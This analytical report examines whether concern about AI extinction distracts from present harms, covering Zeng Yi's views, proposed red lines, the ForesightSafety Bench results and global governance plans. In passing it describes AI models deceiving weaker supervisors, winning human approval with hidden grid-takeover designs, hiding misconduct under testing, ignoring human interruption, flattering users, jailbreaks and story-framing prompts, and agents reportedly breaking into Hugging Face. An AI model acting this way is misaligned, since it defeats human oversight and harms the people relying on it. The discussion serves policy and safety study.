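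Well before the quarrel, the safety researcher Krakovna (2018) granted in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* that the two causes might compete for media coverage. She thought alarmist articles had harmed the study of advanced AI so much that she would be "very happy" if journalists stopped writing about superintelligence and covered today's systems. The Future of Life Institute republished her essay five years before its letter put advanced AI on front pages around the world.

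Talking about present harms may even help people who fear extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern about AI rises when people hear about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations, which know about persuasion but also have a stake in it. If they are right, campaigners against superintelligence lose part of their audience when they leave out present harms, and the worry about dilution is weak as far as public attention is concerned.

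### Money and researchers

Showing that one cause has taken money from the other would require knowing what donors would have done otherwise. Relevant evidence would include whether the same foundations cut their grants for work on bias as they increased those for alignment, and whether researchers changed fields when they did. No one seems to have compiled this evidence. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large US funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, directed $336 million to alignment research, but this doesn't show that anyone else lost a grant.

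Krakovna argued that the two fields hardly competed for funding. Donors who cared about superintelligence would not have funded anything else, she wrote, so the fields had "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". This is plausible for a foundation with a fixed mission, but less so for a government research council, which can spend a single budget on either field. Krakovna also thought that so few researchers had moved into advanced AI safety that other fields hardly noticed, and that the two kinds of work attracted different people anyway. The field was very small in 2018. The conference counts from 2020 to 2025 show that her point about researcher numbers is out of date, though the two kinds of work may still attract different people.

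Co-authorship data offer some indirect evidence. Roytburg and Miller mapped the co-authors of 6,442 papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. After five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, against 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random. They regard this separation as a problem. But if the camps draw on different people, they are not competing much for talent, which weakens that part of the distraction objection.

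The headline figure also overstates the separation. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used terms from both fields. These people could presumably work on either kind of risk, so time they spend on one reduces the time they have for the other. Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the camps fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps. When they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from how researchers in general collaborate.

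Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh placed 95.4 per cent of their papers in a category they call disengagement. They describe this as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields, but their scoring, which they did with an AI model and partly checked by hand, shows only that a paper barely discusses the other field and can't establish that the omission was deliberate. A study of errors in facial recognition, for example, has little need to mention superintelligence. The finding does suggest that the quarrel takes up little research time, at least in formal papers, and much of it takes place on social media. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding out of their analysis but suggest that it may be one of the main causes of the hostility.

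### Political will

Distraction would do the most damage by weakening political will, because a law can't protect anyone if parliament never debates it. To show that this has happened, a critic would have to find a proposal on present harms that failed or was scaled back because legislators were focused on extinction risk. Loi and colleagues offer evidence of access to legislators. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators in charge of the US Senate's forums on AI policy. This is a good reason to ask who advises legislators, but it does not identify a measure that anyone dropped. Bryson's suspicion about the European AI Act could at least be checked, and the Act became law the following year.

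Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. As they reconstruct it, such talk has four effects that draw effort away from those harms: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

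Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation than fear. They note that executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the objection is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from a training dataset might do nothing to prevent extinction.

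One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so a reader may want to check the reasoning carefully. The veto is strong evidence against the idea that politicians are preoccupied with extinction, because Newsom did more about present harms than about catastrophic ones. The bills he signed are weaker evidence, because they show that legislators had not forgotten present harms, but not how many more such bills they might have passed without the fight over catastrophic risk.

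Sætra and Danaher treat the problem as one of risk management, and their approach is a good answer to the claim that an institution can't deal with two risks at once. A chemical company may face a spill this year and the end of its business model in twenty years, and competent directors plan for both. They rank the risks by likelihood and impact, make the response proportionate, and then decide whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, transfer it or stop the activity that causes it. A government can use the same method to act against discrimination by AI while it prepares for loss of control.

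But a company's board controls its whole budget, and no such body allocates the world's attention to AI. Sætra and Danaher concede that if attention is scarce, critics could conclude that suppressing some approaches is morally right. They also doubt that the method would win over critics who see talk of extinction as part of a sinister political agenda, because these critics object to including the risk on the chart at all. The chart also doesn't show how likely extinction is, which Häggström considers perhaps the most important question in the dispute. The answer matters because even a small diversion of effort is wasted if the danger is imaginary, while silence about a real danger is reckless.

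### What Zeng's argument answers

Zeng appears never to have replied to the distraction objection by name, but he agrees with its proponents on one point. The DAIR statement complained that inflated descriptions of AI lead people to trust ChatGPT uncritically and to blame the machine for what its builders do. Two months later, Zeng said he had signed the letter the statement attacked partly because he had nearly the same worry, that people hand responsibility to a tool that cannot bear it.

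He can hold both views because he thinks misplaced trust in present systems is one of the paths to extinction. This is his best answer to the objection about public attention. A journalist who explains his short-term warning has to write about disinformation and careless automation, which the ethicists want covered. They might still object to the word "extinction", but they could not say that he had drawn attention away from their concerns.

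Some people fear that attention to near-term risks will dilute efforts to prevent extinction. Zeng can reply that if AI of the present kind could kill everyone, work on the safety of present systems is part of that effort. The strength of this reply depends on how likely his short-term path to extinction is. A funder who thought superintelligence a hundred times likelier than present-day AI to end humanity would still have reason to spend nearly everything on that risk.

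Zeng's argument is less helpful to AlgorithmWatch, and could even make its problem worse. If present harms matter because they might lead to extinction, there is again no reason to attend to the ones that plainly won't. No plausible chain of events leads from a biased hiring tool or a fake pornographic video to human extinction. The Beijing AI Principles show that Zeng has other reasons to care about such harms, but those reasons come from his ethics, and his claim about extinction adds nothing to them.

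The argument also does not remove the need to choose. A ministry that can pay for ten research teams has to divide them between testing military warning systems, studying disinformation or discrimination, and working on how to control superintelligence. Zeng's 2023 view that short-term risks were "much more pressing" would have favoured the teams studying present systems. The prohibition on superintelligence that he now supports needs few research teams, but both it and laws against present harms need a great deal of political will. The competition would ease if a single law or research programme could address both kinds of risk.

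## Can the same policies and research deal with both?

Well before the quarrel of 2023, some researchers argued that the same policies and research could deal with both. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called it a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. They wrote that today's research directions, policies and collaborations could greatly affect what happens later, so people who worry about the long term should care how these turn out. For instance, a regulator that inspects credit-scoring software trains staff who could later inspect more dangerous systems. People who work on present harms could in turn use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

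That gives each group a reason to read the other's work, but it doesn't show that one measure will reduce both risks. A policy that helps now can do harm later. For example, a subsidy that spreads AI quickly through hospitals might save patients and also help fund the race to superintelligence.

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the American law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) made the stronger claim that serious harms of both kinds require government oversight at every major stage of an AI system's life: design, training, deployment and later adjustments by developers. Their clearest example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The testers can check whether it produces toxic text, how easily people can manipulate it, how it behaves in unfamiliar situations and how much dangerous information it holds.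 Rules on the ownership and governance of AI companies would help make laboratories obey the law and would discourage a race to release unsafe models. Liability for accidents, such as those involving self-driving cars, would push developers to test more carefully.

They also argued that legislators can amend an existing AI law more easily than they can write a new one, and that fear of catastrophe may win over people who don't usually care about privacy or discrimination.

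Red teaming is a better example than liability. It does serve both purposes, but testers who look for slurs won't discover that a model can help design a pathogen unless somebody also hires a biologist. Liability is weaker against catastrophe because it relies on companies expecting to pay damages. No company could pay for millions of deaths, and there would be nobody to sue after extinction.

*Bridging the gap*, a paper on collaboration between the near-term and long-term camps, proposes that they use a notion from law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on why it is right. One legislator might vote for compulsory incident reports because she fears fraud, and another because he fears an AI takeover. They may still disagree later about which incidents companies must report.

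### One method for now, another for later

Zeng does not think one technical method will work for both near-term and long-term risks. He explained why in a January 2026 People's Daily dialogue with the newspaper's commentator Peng Fei, which China Daily excerpted in English a month later. He said that a repeated cycle of attack, defence and evaluation could effectively solve typical problems such as privacy leaks and false information.

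Zeng didn't spell out the steps, but the usual ones are simple. For example, testers ask a model for a private person's home address, first directly and then inside a story in which a character needs it. If the story gets the model to reveal the address, developers train the model to refuse such requests or add a filter. The testers then measure how often the model still reveals the address, invent new tricks and start again.

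Zeng expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main current method of alignment, to fail for superintelligence. People compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a superintelligence submits two designs for a national power grid, and the more attractive one contains a hidden way to take control of the grid. If no engineer can find the flaw, the raters will choose that design, and the system will learn to produce plans that look safe to people, whether or not they are.

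Zeng, Zhao and colleagues also doubt the obvious fixes. One is to have a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. In experiments, researchers used a GPT-2-level model to supervise GPT-4 and recovered much of GPT-4's ability. But a stronger system might learn to deceive a supervisor that can't catch it, and a real superintelligence might have no motive to remain a learner. Other researchers have AI systems debate each other before a human judge, or criticise and revise their own answers. Zeng and his co-authors object that the machine still wouldn't recognise the values behind the guidelines as its own. This is why he wants a superintelligence to develop moral intuition and empathy for itself.

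Zeng's two methods partly overlap. The outside supervision in his plan for superintelligence uses automated red teaming to find where an AI's values differ from people's, so that people or machines can correct it. This is the same cycle of attack, defence and evaluation, with AI doing more of the work, so better tools for testing today's chatbots would contribute to it directly. The research on machine empathy would help present users less, because developers can stop a chatbot from revealing an address without giving it a sense of self.

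The cycle also covers only part of what Zeng has called short-term risk. The short-term path to extinction he described in 2023 depended on people trusting a machine too much. Testing can make the machine more reliable, but that might lead a general to trust it even more.

### Red lines for extinction

In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue that existential risks need their own rules. They define an existential event by three measures that also apply to any other risk: involvement (the share of humanity affected), intensity (how badly it harms those people) and persistency (how long recovery takes).

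A hiring program that marks women down, as one of Amazon's did, has low involvement because it affects only people who apply to the companies that use it. Its intensity is moderate, since missing out on a job can damage a family's finances for years but seldom kills anyone. Its persistency depends on what the companies do next. If they scrap the program, hiring may return to normal within months, but if they train the next program on the biased hires, the discrimination can go on for decades.

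A superintelligence that seized the world's farmland and power stations for its own computers and left everyone to starve would score the maximum on all three measures, because nothing would ever return to normal. None of the measures accounts for likelihood, however, so a government could use them to judge how bad each event would be but not to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

Zeng, Guan and colleagues also distinguish reactive governance, which responds to AI's present and near-term effects as they change, from proactive governance, which prepares for long-term effects. Both kinds can be preventive or constructive. A ban on some uses of facial recognition is reactive and preventive. Among proactive measures, red lines against extinction are preventive, while research on giving future AI human values is constructive.

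They see a gap in existing rules. The European Union's AI Act, China's ethics reviews of high-risk research and the US risk management framework target specific dangers rather than extinction. Principles for good machine behaviour, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, describe what an AI should do when it works properly, but red lines have to protect people when an AI fails.

In their model of a catastrophe, something triggers a fault, the AI starts to harm people, and the harm grows until it threatens everyone. Rules can remove likely triggers, speed up the response to a fault, or put obstacles between the fault and the catastrophe. They propose four red lines on this basis. The last column below is this report's addition and applies each line to present harms.

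| Red line | Catastrophe it should prevent | Present harm it could also prevent |
|---|---|---|
| AI must not bypass or mislead effective human oversight | AI deceives its supervisors and gains power | A software agent hides its mistakes from the person who checks them |
| AI must not help anyone to target masses of people without their consent | A terrorist takes control of every self-driving car | Mass surveillance and manipulation |
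| AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure or the environment without human authorisation | AI copies itself and consumes resources without limit | Cyberattacks on hospitals or power networks |
| AI must not do independent research on technology that does not benefit humanity | AI develops new weapons of mass destruction, or improves itself unchecked | Few, if any |

The overlap is larger than the case for separate rules might suggest, but far from complete. A biased hiring program crosses none of these lines, and a law against discrimination would not stop an AI from rewriting the rules of a power network, so Zeng, Guan and colleagues are right that the two sets of rules complement each other.

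The Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Zeng signed, lists five red lines. He and his co-authors call that list somewhat ad hoc and fit all five into their own red lines on oversight, infrastructure and research. Their red line about masses of people has no counterpart in the statement.

The drafters acknowledge that their wording still needs work. They haven't defined the "critical decisions" that people must control, and they note that an AI could influence huge numbers of people through social media without breaking any formal rule. The line on oversight has a bigger problem, because it forbids AI even to have the capability to mislead its overseers. Present systems may already have crossed it, since a later paper by Zeng cites evidence that language models can induce false beliefs. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would also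 have crossed the line on infrastructure, which covers cyberattacks. Rules meant for a future catastrophe would therefore need to be enforced now.

They also deliberately leave out catastrophes in which a person misreads an AI's answer. This doesn't contradict Zeng's later warning about misunderstanding, because the drafters never say that the excluded risks are small, and they ask for future work on them. The exclusion applies only to a person who misinterprets a sound analysis, so it doesn't cover the officer in the nuclear scenario, whose mistake begins with an AI fault.

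But the red lines would not stop that officer, because he keeps the final decision, as the red line on oversight requires. Preventing his mistake takes rules for people, such as a minimum time for officers to check a warning and limits on what companies may claim their products understand. The narrower scope removes the inconsistency, but it leaves much of the short-term path to extinction that Zeng describes without a red line.

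### One test for 94 risks

Zeng's team has since put both kinds of risk into a single test. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Zeng as a corresponding author, divides AI safety into 94 classes of risk. Thirty concern harmful content, such as hate speech and privacy violations, and 24 concern particular industries, such as finance and health care. Seven concern catastrophic and existential risks, including self-replication, power-seeking and autonomous weapons. The other 33 cover autonomous agents, science, robots, social behaviour and the environment.

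The team took some questions from older tests and wrote others. To write the new ones, safety researchers drafted examples, an AI model expanded them into more scenarios, and people checked the results. To test for flattery, the team added a remark to multiple-choice questions saying that the user believed a wrong answer was right, then checked whether the model agreed. In much of the test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged whether each response was unsafe. The violation rate is the percentage of responses that were unsafe.

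Tong and colleagues tested 22 models. Most did well on harmful content when nobody tried to trick them, but much worse on newer risks. The table gives percentage violation rates for four of the models.

| Model | Harmful content, asked directly | Ignoring human interruption | Unsafe actions as a robot | Catastrophic and existential risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 69.4 | 12.0 |
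| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 22.0 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 82.0 | 12.7 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 11.7 | 100.0 | 65.5 | 36.7 |

The models' scores in these columns don't rise and fall together, as they would if safety were a single skill. Llama produced no harmful content but failed more than half of the existential-risk tests. The DeepSeek model had the worst content score but did better on existential risks than 13 of the other 21 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best existential-risk score and the worst score on the robot tests. A developer who fixes today's familiar problems can't assume that doing so will fix the others.

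Tong and colleagues suggest that models do well on harmful content because developers have known about it longest and have trained against it. This supports Zeng's confidence in the attack, defence and evaluation cycle. When the team used five jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced harmful content 33 per cent of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, less than 2 per cent. But the jailbreaks came from a public collection, so developers could have prepared for them, and the result is little evidence of how the models would handle unpublished attacks.

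The benchmark also offers some evidence for Zeng's doubts about human feedback. Every model gave in to the user's wrong answer in 20 to 45 per cent of the flattery tests, which Tong and colleagues take as a sign of the limits of training on human feedback. Because people tend to reward agreement, models learn to agree. The exact rates mean little, since each model answered only about 20 questions. Still, flattery is a clear case of a present harm that could also be an early sign of a later one. A patient may get bad medical advice from a model that has learned to agree, and a more capable system could win its supervisors' approval in the same way.

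Among the seven existential classes, "loss of human agency" had the worst results, with an average violation rate of about 79 per cent. The term means that people come to depend on AI so heavily that they stop thinking and deciding for themselves. This is close to the misplaced trust Zeng complained of in 2023, and by counting it as an existential risk, his team includes part of what the red lines leave out.

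Other results are harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues write that power-seeking grows non-linearly as models gain autonomy, but the rates they report mostly fall from one model to its successor. The rate fell from 43 per cent for GPT-4o to zero for GPT-5.2, and from 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 10 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Better training may explain this, but Zeng also told Peng Fei that models hide misconduct when they realise they are being tested, and a test made of written scenarios can't easily distinguish these explanations. Using GPT-4o as the judge is another weakness, since it gave unsafe answers to 61 per cent of the existential questions itself.

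### Shared monitoring, separate remedies

Zeng told Peng that creating the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making one safe for everybody would. He had already worked on a plan for such cooperation with Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2019 argument for bridging the two camps. He and ÓhÉigeartaigh also chair the research network AIR Net and issued its *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), in which they ask researchers to take a long-term view and to warn of ethical risks in good time.

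*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) sets out a plan in a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. It deals in turn with fast and unpredictable technical change, misuse such as fraud and deepfakes, and major global risks, including threats to human survival.

Some of its measures apply to every kind of risk. Countries would share a network for tracking new AI technology, platforms for safety tests, and standards that they review regularly. Other measures target particular risks. To counter misuse, the contributors propose a system for tracing AI-generated content across borders and standard procedures for collecting evidence. For catastrophic risks, they want emergency powers to suspend dangerous research, halt the deployment of a model and freeze financial flows. Experts would meet regularly about routine risks, and state representatives or heads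 of government would discuss critical ones.

This division seems sensible and fits the benchmark results, in which one test revealed problems that will need different solutions. But the World Internet Conference report lists 25 mechanisms without ranking them, which obscures their conflicts. Its contributors want computing power, algorithms and data to flow across borders to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, but they also want international control of the same resources to prevent misuse. They call for "controlled" sharing, but a government still has to decide whether a poorer country may have a powerful model that could also help someone make a weapon.

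The same conflict arises over open models, which anyone can download and modify. Laws on immediate harms might deter open-source development, which Tokson and colleagues count as an advantage because regulators find such development hard to control. But open models also let outside researchers look for bias and help small companies avoid depending on a few large ones. Tong and colleagues found that the open model Qwen 2.5 72B and the closed Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an average violation rate of 10.5 per cent, and they advise governments not to use openness as the main criterion of risk. That average doesn't establish that open and closed models are equally risky, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and its developer can't recall it.

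Emergency powers could also do harm in the short term. If a government halts a model that shows signs of escaping control, it may also cut off hospitals and benefit offices that rely on the model. Hospitals would need a way to keep working without it, and somebody would have to pay for that years before any emergency.
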